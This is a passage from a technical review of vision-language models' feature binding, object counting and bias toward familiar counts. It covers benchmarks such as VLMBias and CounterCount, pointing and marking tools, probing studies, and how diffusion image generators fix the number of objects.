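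Cropping affected the models differently. On the same questions, it cut LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate from 34.3 to 15.2 percent and MiniCPM's from 21.8 to 11.2 percent. These two models seem to confuse objects, or to pick the wrong one when they have to find "the third from the left". InternVL3's rate hardly changed, and the two commercial models' rates rose slightly. For these three models, the benchmark gives little evidence that competing objects cause the errors, although cropping may have introduced new errors by removing context or changing the scale.

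### Looking at one region at a time

If too many objects at once cause the interference, a model might do better by processing them one at a time. Prompting models to do this has mixed results. When Xu and colleagues told the open models to list all the objects and their colours from left to right before answering, InternVL3's misbinding rate fell by 4.4 points, but LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by 22.6 points.

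Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, also changed the picture. They drew three horizontal lines across it, numbered the resulting four rows, and told the model to scan the rows in order. They tested this in June 2025 on tasks like those of Campbell and colleagues. The table gives results for flat coloured shapes, without and with the lines. The search score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on pictures with the target and one on pictures without it, so a model that always answers "no" scores 0.

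| Model | Search score | Counting accuracy | Errors per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.73 | 12.0% → 38.8% | 1.94 → 1.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 → 0.66 | 8.5% → 10.7% | 3.01 → 2.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 → 0.02 | 6.3% → 19.1% | 3.65 → 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 → 0.40 | 5.8% → 40.8% | 8.12 → 7.39 |

Izadi and colleagues interpret the gains as better binding. On every task, adding lines to the picture helped GPT-4o more than telling it to think step by step. But the lines helped least with descriptions, the task that depends most directly on pairing colours with shapes. GPT-4o made only 16 percent fewer errors on that task, and Llama 4 made more. In three-dimensional scenes, GPT-4o's descriptions didn't improve.

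The lines seem to improve counting largely by helping models keep track of the count. On a subset of the pictures, GPT-4o counted correctly 16.9 percent of the time without lines, 31.6 percent with numbered rows, and only 19.1 percent when the rows had no numbers. Columns and grids did not help much either. With the lines, Qwen2.5-VL was right on 45, 59 and 77 percent of pictures with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but on only 13 and 10 percent of those with 14 and 18. The high scores are all for multiples of four, so the model may have counted as if the four rows held equal numbers of objects.

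The evidence that the lines help is stronger for search. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.48 to at least 0.70 with rows, columns or a grid, and the numbers made little difference. Dividing the picture seems to make a combination of features easier to find, although some of the gain may come from weakening the models' tendency to answer "no".

A model that points writes the coordinates of each object before it describes the object or gives an answer. Pointing does not alter the image, and models can also use it to count. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, investigated what pointing changes inside the model.

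They first looked for the source of the interference in Qwen2.5-VL, where embeddings of objects that shared one feature were moderately similar, as expected from a compositional code. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with that of an ideal compositional code and at 0.63 with that of a conjunctive one, which supports what Campbell and colleagues had inferred from the errors alone. When the model searched for a target among 49 distractors, it attended mainly to those that shared the target's colour or shape.

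In Molmo, an open model trained to point at objects, attention focused on one object at a time, near the coordinates the model was writing. The training did not directly reward this. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model wrote the second object's coordinates. The effect was strongest in layer 19, in a group of heads they call search heads.

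The team then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 search pictures with 50 letters each and at most one target. One version was trained to answer immediately. The other, the pointing version, was trained to write each letter's coordinates, shape and colour first, and to stop when it reached the target. On new combinations of colour and letter, both were nearly always right when there was a single target. Adding targets should make the task easier, but only the pointing version stayed accurate. The version that answered immediately had apparently learned a shortcut, perhaps looking for one object that differed from the others. After training, the pointing version also attended more to the target and much less to the distractors.

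Both versions were given the same pictures, so easier input can't explain this gain. But the pointing version received much more information in training, because its examples gave the features of every object instead of a single word. Haputhanthri and colleagues checked for this with a version that listed every object's shape and colour but wrote dots in place of the coordinates. It did worse, as did a version that wrote the coordinates after the description. Longer answers or more detailed labels are therefore not enough to explain the gain.

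The need to write the coordinates first fits the account of position indices. Writing them makes the model select one place before it retrieves any features, and this step seems to fail when objects share features. The need for this order, together with the change in attention, makes pointing much better evidence of improved binding than lines or crops. So far the evidence comes from models trained separately for each narrow task, with a worked example of pointing for every training picture. Haputhanthri and colleagues consider such training impractical for a broad range of tasks and suggest reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without needing worked examples, as a possible alternative.

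## How vision-language models count

Pointing makes a model deal with objects one at a time, as counting requires. A model can miscount because it fails to separate the instances, loses track of them or states the wrong total. In October 2026, Jia and colleagues tested nine VLMs on 682 images to find where counts go wrong. They first asked for only a number, then gave the models a tool for marking each object.

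### Dots and photographs

The simplest images show 1 to 200 black dots on a white background, arranged in rows, at random or in clusters. Extra sets contain very small dots, dots that touch, or red dots among blue ones. The photographs come from existing collections. Those from FSC-147 show 8 to 80 objects each, and those from PixMo-Count show 2 to 10.

Jia and colleagues summarise each model's dot-counting results as R80, the largest number of dots up to which its exact-match accuracy stays at 80 percent or more. They first fit a curve to the accuracies that can only stay level or fall as the number of dots rises, which keeps a chance dip at one number from determining R80. The table gives R80 with its 95 percent confidence interval, and exact-match accuracy on 240 images given to all nine models.

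| Model | R80 | Dots, up to 60 | Photographs, 8–80 objects | Photographs, 2–10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 100% | 52% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 96% | 51% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 72% | 24% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 48% | 25% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 36% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 48% | 12% | 67% |
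| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 52% | 11% | 62% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 54% | 14% | 59% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 66% | 22% | 74% |

R80 ranges from 3 to 150, but the lower end is uncertain. Grok 4.20 has the lowest R80, yet it answered correctly on more dot pictures than five of the other models did. Grok 4.20, Grok 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on only a small subset of the images. With so few pictures for each number of dots, one or two mistakes can change R80 a lot.

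Models with a reasoning-effort setting ran at low effort, so the results may understate what some of them can do. Even when answering directly, Gemini 3.7 Flash produced a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 for pictures of 150 dots, so its long range may come from working through the dots in hidden text. The Qwen models produced no hidden reasoning, and their accuracy fell soon after the human limit for subitizing.

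Photographs are much harder to count than dots, even for the best models. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly in every dot picture in the shared set but in only 52 percent of the photographs with 8 to 80 objects. On the full set of 200 such photographs, it was right on 70 percent of those with 8 to 25 objects and 22.5 percent of those with 61 to 80. In the last group, its answers were off by 5.5 on average, so it was usually close.

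The number of objects can't explain this gap, since the same model counts 60 dots without trouble. Contact between objects isn't enough to explain it either. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on all 12 pictures of touching dots, while the Qwen models, Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini were right on at most a third of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash also gave a wrong number for 5 of 60 photographs with only two to four objects. Keeping track of so few objects is easy, so these errors probably come from failing to recognise the objects or from differences between the model's answers and the labels in what counts as an object.

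### Seeing the instances

Dense scenes make it harder to tell objects apart, as the results for detectors and segmenters showed. In *UNICBench*, Rong, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects VLMs. The benchmark's 5,300 images range from airfields with a handful of planes to crowds averaging about 356 people. The researchers tested 21 models, most released in 2025, and told each to reply with only a number.

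The best model, InternVL3.5-241B, gave the exact count for 21.9 percent of the questions. Only three models came within 20 percent of the true count more than half the time. GPT-5 mini, one of those three, had a mean absolute error of 2.1 for counts up to 10, 10 for counts from 11 to 100, and 155 for counts above 100. Some models ran with reduced reasoning, including GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at the minimal setting, so the benchmark mostly measures quick answers.

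Rong and colleagues propose three causes of counting errors. First, models learn mainly from image descriptions, which rarely give the location of each instance. Second, image patches compress small, tightly packed objects. Third, when a model is uncertain, it tends to output a round number, especially for kinds of crowded scene that were rare in its training data. All three are plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test them separately.

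Smaller experiments give more direct evidence about the first step of counting. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) used drawings of up to 50 non-overlapping objects and changed one property at a time. Errors grew with the number of objects and with patterns such as stripes or checks. On patterned backgrounds, the open model Kimi-VL was off by an average of 45 percent of the true count when the prompt asked for "distinct objects". The error fell to about 10 percent when the prompt asked for objects of a named colour. The pictures were the same, so much of the original error must have come from deciding what counted as an object. Even with the better prompt, Kimi-VL gave the exact number only 26 percent of the time.

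Sengupta and colleagues suspected that the models spread their attention too thinly over the picture. They doubled the weight that the language model gives to image tokens and, in a separate test, increased the weight of only the patches that contained objects. The gains were modest at best. This suggests that the amount of attention on the objects is not the main limit on counting, although such a crude adjustment may also disturb other parts of the computation.

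Patch boundaries matter less than one might expect when objects are large and clearly separate. In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) placed one to nine simple shapes in the cells of a 9-by-9 grid. Five of the seven models counted tightly grouped shapes more accurately than scattered ones, although the researchers had expected groups to be harder because neighbours might share a patch. PaliGemma 2 was a clear exception, with 60 percent accuracy on grouped shapes and 78 percent on scattered ones.

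Other shapes in the picture lowered accuracy more. When the models had to count large magenta circles, adding small red stars lowered accuracy by 14 points on average. Adding large red circles, which shared the targets' size and shape, lowered it by 23. This resembles the interference in search tasks. A model can miscount here by including the wrong objects, even if it keeps every shape separate.

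### Keeping track with marks

The marking tool of Jia and colleagues records which objects a model includes in its count. The model writes coordinates, and a program draws a numbered dot at each. The program doesn't detect objects, so the model alone chooses the positions. The model then receives the marked picture and a prompt to check for objects with no mark or two marks. It can use the tool up to six times before it answers.

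A second program checks the marks by pairing them with the objects' true positions so that the total distance is as small as possible. It rejects any pair further apart than half the typical distance between neighbouring objects or 15 pixels, whichever is larger. Unpaired objects count as omissions. Unpaired marks count as duplicates if they lie within this limit of an object and as phantoms otherwise.

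The table gives the errors per 100 objects on the dots and the denser photographs. Pointing error is the typical distance between a correct mark and its object, in thousandths of the picture's shorter side. The last column shows how often the stated total matched the number of marks.

| Model | Pointing error | Omissions | Duplicates | Phantoms | Total matches marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 90% |
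| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1 | 27.6 | 3.9 | 21.2 | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 85.7 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 | 22.1 | 1.4 | 22.4 | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 46.6 | 10.6 | 45.3 | 95% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.4 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 100.4 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 | 51% |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.1 | 69.1 | 2.9 | 52.7 | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 79.4 | 2.2 | 31.9 | 65% |

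These figures mix failures to find objects with failures to point at them. If a model sees a dot but puts its mark too far away, the audit records both an omission and a phantom. On a dot picture 768 pixels wide, GPT-5 mini's pointing error is about 31 pixels, more than twice the radius of a dot, even among only the marks that the audit accepts. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly marked only 22 percent of the objects but stated the right total for 62 percent of the dot pictures in the same runs, so its marks evidently don't show how many objects it had noticed.

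The audit is more informative for models that point well. On the denser photographs, Flash-Lite left 38 of every 100 objects unmarked but marked only about four twice. Jia and colleagues compare this with children, who lose their place more often than they count an item twice. But a model may also leave an object unmarked because it never recognised it, and the audit doesn't show which error occurred.

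A model can give the correct total even when some of its marks are wrong. In a photograph of 46 logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro first answered 32. With the marking tool, it placed 46 marks and gave the correct total because its errors cancelled out. It missed two logs, marked another twice and placed one mark where there was no log.

Such improvements were rare. Marking didn't reliably change any model's accuracy on the photographs with 8 to 80 objects. On those with 2 to 10, only Qwen3-VL-32B clearly improved, from 66 to 79 percent. On the dots, Flash-Lite rose from 36 to 50 percent, but four models got clearly worse, and GPT-5 mini fell from 48 to 18 percent.

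Much of the harm from marking objects comes from poor aim, since misplaced marks give a model a false record to count from. The two strongest models already counted the dots almost perfectly, so marking them could barely help. Marks can prevent double counting in dense photographs, but the models that place them accurately rarely double-count. Marking also doesn't help a model find objects it has failed to recognise.

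The models also made little use of the chance to check their marks. Flash-Lite added marks after seeing the first ones in only 17 percent of its runs. Removing the prompt to check its marks raised its accuracy on a subset of images from 40 to 45 percent. With the prompt, it more often gave a higher number without adding marks, and those higher numbers were right only 17 percent of the time. Listing coordinates without seeing the marks worked at least as well as marking in 11 of 15 comparisons.

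Models that point well seem to take their totals from the marks they draw, rather than picking a number first and drawing that many marks. Jia and colleagues tested this by secretly removing one correct mark after the model's first use of the tool. Gemini 3.7 Flash marked the object again in 84 percent of runs and Flash-Lite in 57 percent, and their final answers usually equalled the number of marks visible at the end. GPT-5 mini restored the mark in only 33 percent of runs.

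A model's use of a marking tool doesn't show how it counts without one. On the denser photographs, the number of marks matched the model's direct answer only 10 to 53 percent of the time. In another test, models could place one mark per turn for up to 80 turns. Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped with 68 percent of the dots unmarked but still gave the exact number for 85 percent of the pictures. It must have another way of counting that doesn't depend on visible marks.

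Reversing the order of marking gives further evidence that Flash-Lite has trouble keeping track. When it marked the same dots from top to bottom and then from bottom to top, the two totals agreed 44 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent when it repeated the same order. Part of this gap arose because Flash-Lite found working upwards harder. When the picture was turned upside down, so that it marked the dots in reverse order while still working downwards, the gap shrank from 22 to 10 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave equally consistent totals in either order.

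### Stating the total

A model that has found every object still has to turn this information into a number. In the marking runs, when a model's stated total differed from its number of marks, the total was closer to the true count 83 percent of the time, so the models were often correcting for bad marks.

Other evidence suggests that models sometimes encode the right count but output a wrong one. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (July 2026) studied four open VLMs with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their main test images show one to nine separate objects. They trained three sets of probes on each layer's activation at the last prompt token, just before the model answers. One set predicts the true count, another predicts the model's answer, and the third predicts whether that answer will be wrong.

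The count probes, except for the simplest type, generally scored above 80 percent on F1. With Qwen3-VL-8B they were nearly perfect, although the model itself was right on only 67 to 92 percent of the pictures, depending on the set. The probes for the true count reached their best scores in earlier layers than the probes for the model's answer, so information about the true count seems to be available before the model computes its answer.

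As the earlier experiments with probes showed, information that a probe can read may have no effect on the output. El-Shangiti and colleagues checked this by steering, which means changing an activation while the model runs. If the model answers 6 for a picture of seven objects, the change pushes the activation towards 7 and away from 6:

d = (w₇ − w₆) / ‖w₇ − w₆‖

x′ = x + α · RMS(x) · d

Here x is the original activation, w₇ and w₆ are the probe's weights for the two counts, and α sets the strength of the push. RMS(x), the typical size of the activation's entries, scales the push to the activation. In InternVL2-1B, the only model steered, accuracy on one set of pictures rose from about 27 percent to 46 percent at the best strength. Accuracy on two other sets rose by 6 to 8 points. Pushing in random directions produced no such gains, and very strong pushes hurt performance.

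The test shows that the probe's directions affect the answer, but not that the model had encoded the right count, because the researchers used the true count to choose the direction. A push towards 7 could produce the answer "seven" even if the original activation contained no information about that number. The probes' accuracy on pictures not used in their training is still the stronger evidence that the model encodes the correct count but reports a wrong one.

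In another method, El-Shangiti and colleagues told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again whenever a probe predicted an error. The gain averaged 5.3 percentage points across models and datasets. The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B on one set, where accuracy rose from 34.6 to 50.2 percent. Asking that model again about every picture did about as well, at 50.9 percent. The probe was more useful for InternVL2-1B, which rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent on the same set when asked again selectively but fell to 23.5 percent when asked again every time.

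Alghisi and colleagues had found a similar gap in October 2025 and attributed it to the output layer, which turns the final token's activation into a word. They trained a linear probe on each layer of several VLMs. At the last layer, the probe predicted the count almost perfectly from the final token's activation. The output layer, using the same activation, was about 30 points less accurate in LLaVA-OneVision, and the other models showed a similar pattern.

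The probe's score may be too high. The test pictures repeat 729 layouts, each drawn with 24 kinds of shape, so a probe that saw a layout in training could recognise it again in another colour. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Alghisi and colleagues retrained only each model's output layer, using other kinds of shape in other positions. Accuracy on the drawings rose by 14 to 21 points. Since the activations stayed the same, they must have contained information about the count that the original output layer had not used.

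On photographs with up to nine objects, retraining the output layer raised accuracy by only 4.5 points on average, to 62 percent. So most of those errors seem to arise before the output layer, or to occur because the count reaches it in a form it can't use. Both studies found that models misreport small counts of clearly separate objects, but neither tested counts above nine. They don't explain why models with far better results on dots fail on photographs of 60 or 80 objects. In those cases, the marks suggest that many objects are missed before the model states a total.

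### Painting dots instead of stating a number

A model can count objects by marking them instead of giving a number. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) gave image generators 500 photographs and told them to paint a small red dot on every object of a given kind. A simple program then counted the round red spots that were not in the original photographs. VLMs answered with a number, as usual, for the same photographs.

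The comparison uses two measures of error. Mean absolute error (MAE) weights every missed object equally. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so a few huge errors can dominate it. A model that is off by 5 on each of 100 pictures has an MAE and an RMSE of 5. A model that is right on 98 pictures and off by 200 on the other two has an MAE of only 4, but an RMSE of about 28.

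| Model | How it counts | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | States a number | 4.4 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | States a number | 6.7 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | States a number | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Paints dots | 7.3 | 15.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Paints dots | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Paints dots | 8.6 | 15.6 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest average error, but every image generator in the table had a lower RMSE than every model that stated a number. The contrast is clearest between GPT-5.4 and GPT-Image-2, because they had the same average error but GPT-Image-2 had a lower RMSE. Four other generators could not do the task and returned pictures without usable dots.

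Di and colleagues attribute the VLMs' lower average error partly to extensive training on counting questions and partly to their output format. The VLMs state a number, which avoids the small errors that painting dots adds. For example, two dots on neighbouring objects can merge into one spot, and red objects in the scene can hide dots or confuse the program that counts them. These errors affect many pictures, so they raise the average error.

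A model can make huge errors more easily when it writes a number than when it paints a dot on each object. It can write "300" as easily as "30", and nothing ties the answer to particular places in the picture. In tests by Rong and colleagues, the smallest InternVL3.5 model was off by an average of 4.5 for counts up to ten but by 16,687 overall, an average that only absurdly large answers can produce. With painting, each missed object or merged pair of dots changes the count by one, and the picture has room for a limited number of dots. That limit also means that painting must undercount the densest scenes.

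A model can still make huge errors when it marks each object it counts. When Qwen3-VL-32B used the marking tool of Jia and colleagues on the full set of dot pictures, its exact-match accuracy rose from 61 to 68 percent, but its average error grew from 1.6 to 17.5. It sometimes kept writing coordinates long after no dots were left to mark.

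## When prior knowledge overrides what is in the picture

A model that states a number without marking the objects can take it from general knowledge instead of the picture. A dog in a photograph almost always has four legs, so a model can usually answer "four" correctly without looking at them. To find out where the answer comes from, researchers alter the picture so that the usual number is wrong. They give the dog a fifth leg, or add a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and ask for a count. Noticing such changes matters outside these tests because image generators sometimes draw extra limbs, and a model that checks their pictures has to detect them.

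### Altered pictures and the models of early 2025

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark, VLMBias, with seven kinds of picture. They tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question correctly on a sample of unaltered pictures. On the benchmark, they averaged 17.05 percent accuracy, and 75.7 percent of their answers were the wrong answer the researchers had predicted from the familiar version.

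| Kind of picture | Alteration | Correct | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of rings, stripes or other parts | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | Lines or shapes changed so that the usual answer is wrong | 51% | 49% |
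| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

The overall average overstates how well the models counted because it includes the illusions. The illusions come with yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing, and half of the illusion pictures are unaltered. Without the illusions, the average falls to 11.4 percent.

Crowding can't explain the results for animals, which had the lowest accuracy even though none had more than five legs. Campbell and colleagues found that models from 2024 could already count about five simple shapes. Crowding may have contributed to the errors on flags and chessboards, since some contain dozens of stars or pieces.

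The expectation can come from the image itself rather than from training. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models often gave the number that fit the pattern.

### Results for newer models

Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, from August 2025, which scored 30.7 percent. It correctly answered 85 percent of the questions about chess pieces but only 5 percent of those about animals.

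Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *CounterCount*, which they first released in May and have since updated with newer models. The test has 554 pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair show the same subject, but one has the usual number of some part and the other has an unusual number, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. Sixteen models chose the count from four options. They averaged 91.6 percent accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9 to 47.5 percent. The best model on the altered pictures, Gemma 4 31B, reached 64.6 percent.

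When the models made an error, they gave the usual number 77 percent of the time, although a random wrong choice would be that number only a third of the time. The share was still about 74 percent when the models had to supply a number themselves. Reasoning was switched off in these tests, but turning it on for four of the models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

A high score on ordinary photographs of spiders and cars is weak evidence that a model is counting. On the altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69 percent for two parts to 20 percent for seven or more. On the unaltered ones, accuracy didn't decline with the number of parts, presumably because the models could rely on the usual number.

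*BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) tested recent models on 128 questions from VLMBias. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, answered 74.7 percent correctly, Claude Haiku 5.5 62.8 percent and GPT-6 Luna 50.8 percent. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 17 percent, because the mix of questions may differ. They do suggest a large improvement, but the models still made many errors.

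### Whether the altered pictures are ambiguous

A model might answer that a five-legged dog has four legs for at least three reasons. The picture may be unclear, the model may fail to detect the extra leg, or it may detect the leg and still give the usual number.

Tests with people make the first explanation unlikely. Vo and colleagues showed the animal pictures to 78 people. Those who saw each picture for two seconds counted the legs correctly in 94 percent of the altered ones. In CounterCount, the majority answer from 25 screened participants per picture was correct for 97.5 percent of the altered pictures, though using the majority answer hides individual mistakes. Vo and colleagues did not test people on their other pictures.

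People make the same mistake when they have very little time. With only 0.2 seconds per picture, Vo and colleagues' participants gave the correct number for half of the altered animals and the usual number for 34 percent. Campbell and colleagues proposed a similar comparison between models and hurried human vision, but the five models did far worse than even these viewers.

"How many legs does this dog have?" could be a question about dogs in general, so Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures were altered and to count only what was visible. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8 percent, so misunderstanding the question can't explain most of the errors.

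### Overlooked or outvoted

The high share of expected answers doesn't prove that prior knowledge overrode what the model detected, because a model that misses the fifth leg will count four even without any prior knowledge of dogs.

Pictures with missing parts are more informative than pictures with added parts. If a dog has three legs and the model answers "four", it has counted a leg that isn't there, and overlooking a part can't explain that error. In CounterCount, the models gave the usual number for 64 to 67 percent of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added. A model could assume that the missing leg is hidden behind another, but people could assume this too, and they rarely answered incorrectly.

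Changing only the question also shows the effect of expectation. Vo and colleagues replaced neutral wording such as "this puzzle" with the subject's name, such as "this Sudoku puzzle". The average accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini fell from 18.4 to 13.7 percent, and from 27 to 9 percent on chess pieces. Alzahrani and colleagues found almost no change when they replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal". The subject may be so obvious in their pictures that naming it adds nothing.

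Vo and colleagues also tested whether the vision encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, captures the extra leg. A probe on the encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3 percent accuracy. The full model was right only 49.7 percent of the time because it answered "four" to almost everything. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides it.

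That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. The five-legged pictures had an extra round of editing, so the probe may have picked up traces of it. The probe also distinguished four plain rectangles from five almost perfectly, while the full model did so only 65.5 percent of the time. Rectangles have no usual number, so this model has trouble turning the information in its encoder into a count even when there is no expectation to overcome.

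Weakening the expectation often produces a different wrong answer instead of the right one. When Vo and colleagues removed or replaced the background, the five models' accuracy rose by 21 points, to 38.1 percent, but the share of answers matching the expectation fell by 41 points. Other wrong answers replaced almost half of these. The accuracy gain has more than one possible cause, because removing the background makes the subject harder to recognise but may also make its parts easier to see.

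In a more controlled version, Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points. That gain may understate the role of recognition, since a model can still identify the animal from the shape of a leg or wing.

In another test by Vo and colleagues, o4-mini received labelled images of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, followed by a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97 to 13 percent, but accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8.3 percent, so most of the new answers were also wrong. GPT-4.1 improved much more, from 9.5 to 60.8 percent, but it could have copied "five" from the example.

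Pointing seems to help with both problems, because the model has to find each part before it gives a total. Molmo-72B, the largest version of the open model trained to point at objects, was right on 49 percent of the altered animals overall and on 90 percent of those where it pointed at the legs. The model chose when to point, so the comparison may not be fair, but the extra legs were evidently visible enough for a model to count. Telling the five general models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy only from 2.1 to 2.8 percent.

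### The five-legged wolf

Zhang and colleagues separated the two causes more directly by making two changes to Qwen3.8-27B. One made the vision encoder process images in finer detail, so that a wolf's legs took up 910 image tokens instead of 36. The other changed a small share of the language model's weights so that it behaved as if prompted to count each part and rely on the image over the usual number.

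They then examined individual pictures from VLMBias. The table shows how many runs gave the right answer. The last column combines 21 runs of four closed models at various reasoning settings.

| Picture | Original model | Finer detail | Counting change | Both | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf with five legs | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 21 |
| Bird with three legs | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 21 |
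| Car logo with five rings | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Shoe with four stripes | 2 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 21 |

For the wolf, GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five" in all three of its runs. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna answered "four" in all 18 of theirs. No model was reliable across the four pictures, and even GPT-6.1 Terra said the bird had two legs every time. The researchers chose pictures on which the original Qwen model usually failed and the modified one succeeded, so the table can't show how common such failures are.

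Similar errors can have different causes. Qwen seems to have overlooked the wolf's fifth leg, since finer detail was enough to correct its answer and the counting change alone was not. With the car logo, it kept answering "four" even with four times as many image tokens for the rings, and only the counting change led it to answer "five". In one of the runs with extra tokens, Qwen identified the car as an Audi in its written reasoning, wrote that the brand's logo has four rings, and then counted four.

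On the 128 questions, finer detail raised Qwen's accuracy from 74.7 to 78.4 percent, and adding the counting change raised it to 91.1 percent. Most of the errors that the two changes corrected therefore seem to have come from how Qwen counted, including its reliance on the usual number, rather than from a lack of visual detail. Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark, because Zhang and colleagues developed the counting change partly on other VLMBias questions, where a model does better if it learns to distrust the usual number.

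## How image generators settle the number of objects

In November 2026, a Chinese web user asked nine image generators for a picture of 13 eggs. Only four drew the right number on the first try, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI集体翻车！“13个鸡蛋”为啥就那么难画？* (2026), and the test spread quickly on Chinese social media. An Upstream News reporter asked Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, for the same picture and got 12 eggs in neat rows (*生成13个鸡蛋难倒一众AI？*, 2026). When the reporter then asked for 14, Doubao replied that it would add one egg to the previous picture, and it drew 13.

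One picture per generator is too few to rank them, because a generator that succeeds on 40 percent of tries has a 40 percent chance of being among the four that succeeded. But the failures are easy to reproduce. Science and Technology Daily suggests that few training pictures show 13 eggs because eggs usually come in boxes of 12, 16 or 30. In China National Radio's *“AI画不对13个鸡蛋”冲上热搜* (2026), Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences adds that 13 is a prime number, so 13 eggs can't fill a tidy rectangle. Both may contribute, but Doubao also drew the wrong number of roses and basketballs when the reporter asked for 14 of each. The prime-number explanation doesn't cover these errors, since 14 objects can stand in two rows of seven, and the egg-box explanation doesn't apply to basketballs.

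### From noise to picture

Many recent diffusion models learn from mixtures of pictures and noise. If x₀ is a training picture and ε an array of random numbers of the same size, the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

where t runs from 0 for the clean picture to 1 for pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and an encoding of the caption. It learns to predict the velocity ε − x₀, which is how fast the mixture changes as t grows. If one entry of the picture is 0.2 and the matching entry of the noise is 1.0, the halfway mixture is 0.6 and the velocity is 0.8.

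To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards, subtracting a small part of the predicted velocity at each step. With perfect predictions and 40 equal steps, the entry in the example would fall by 0.02 per step, from 1.0 to 0.2. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

The number 13 enters this process only through the encoding of the prompt, together with "eggs" and everything else in the text.

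The starting noise is usually the only random part of the process, so the same prompt, noise and settings give the same picture, and researchers can change a single word to see its effect. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested when the number takes effect by changing it in the prompt for only five or six consecutive steps out of 40 or 50. In all three models they timed, inserting a small number such as "two" or "four" moved the count towards that number only during the first few steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model from 2024, this period ends at about the ninth of 40 steps, when t is still 0.91 and the array is mostly noise. The layout takes shape in the same period, so the number has to take effect before there are any distinct objects to count.

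### Training on more counted pictures

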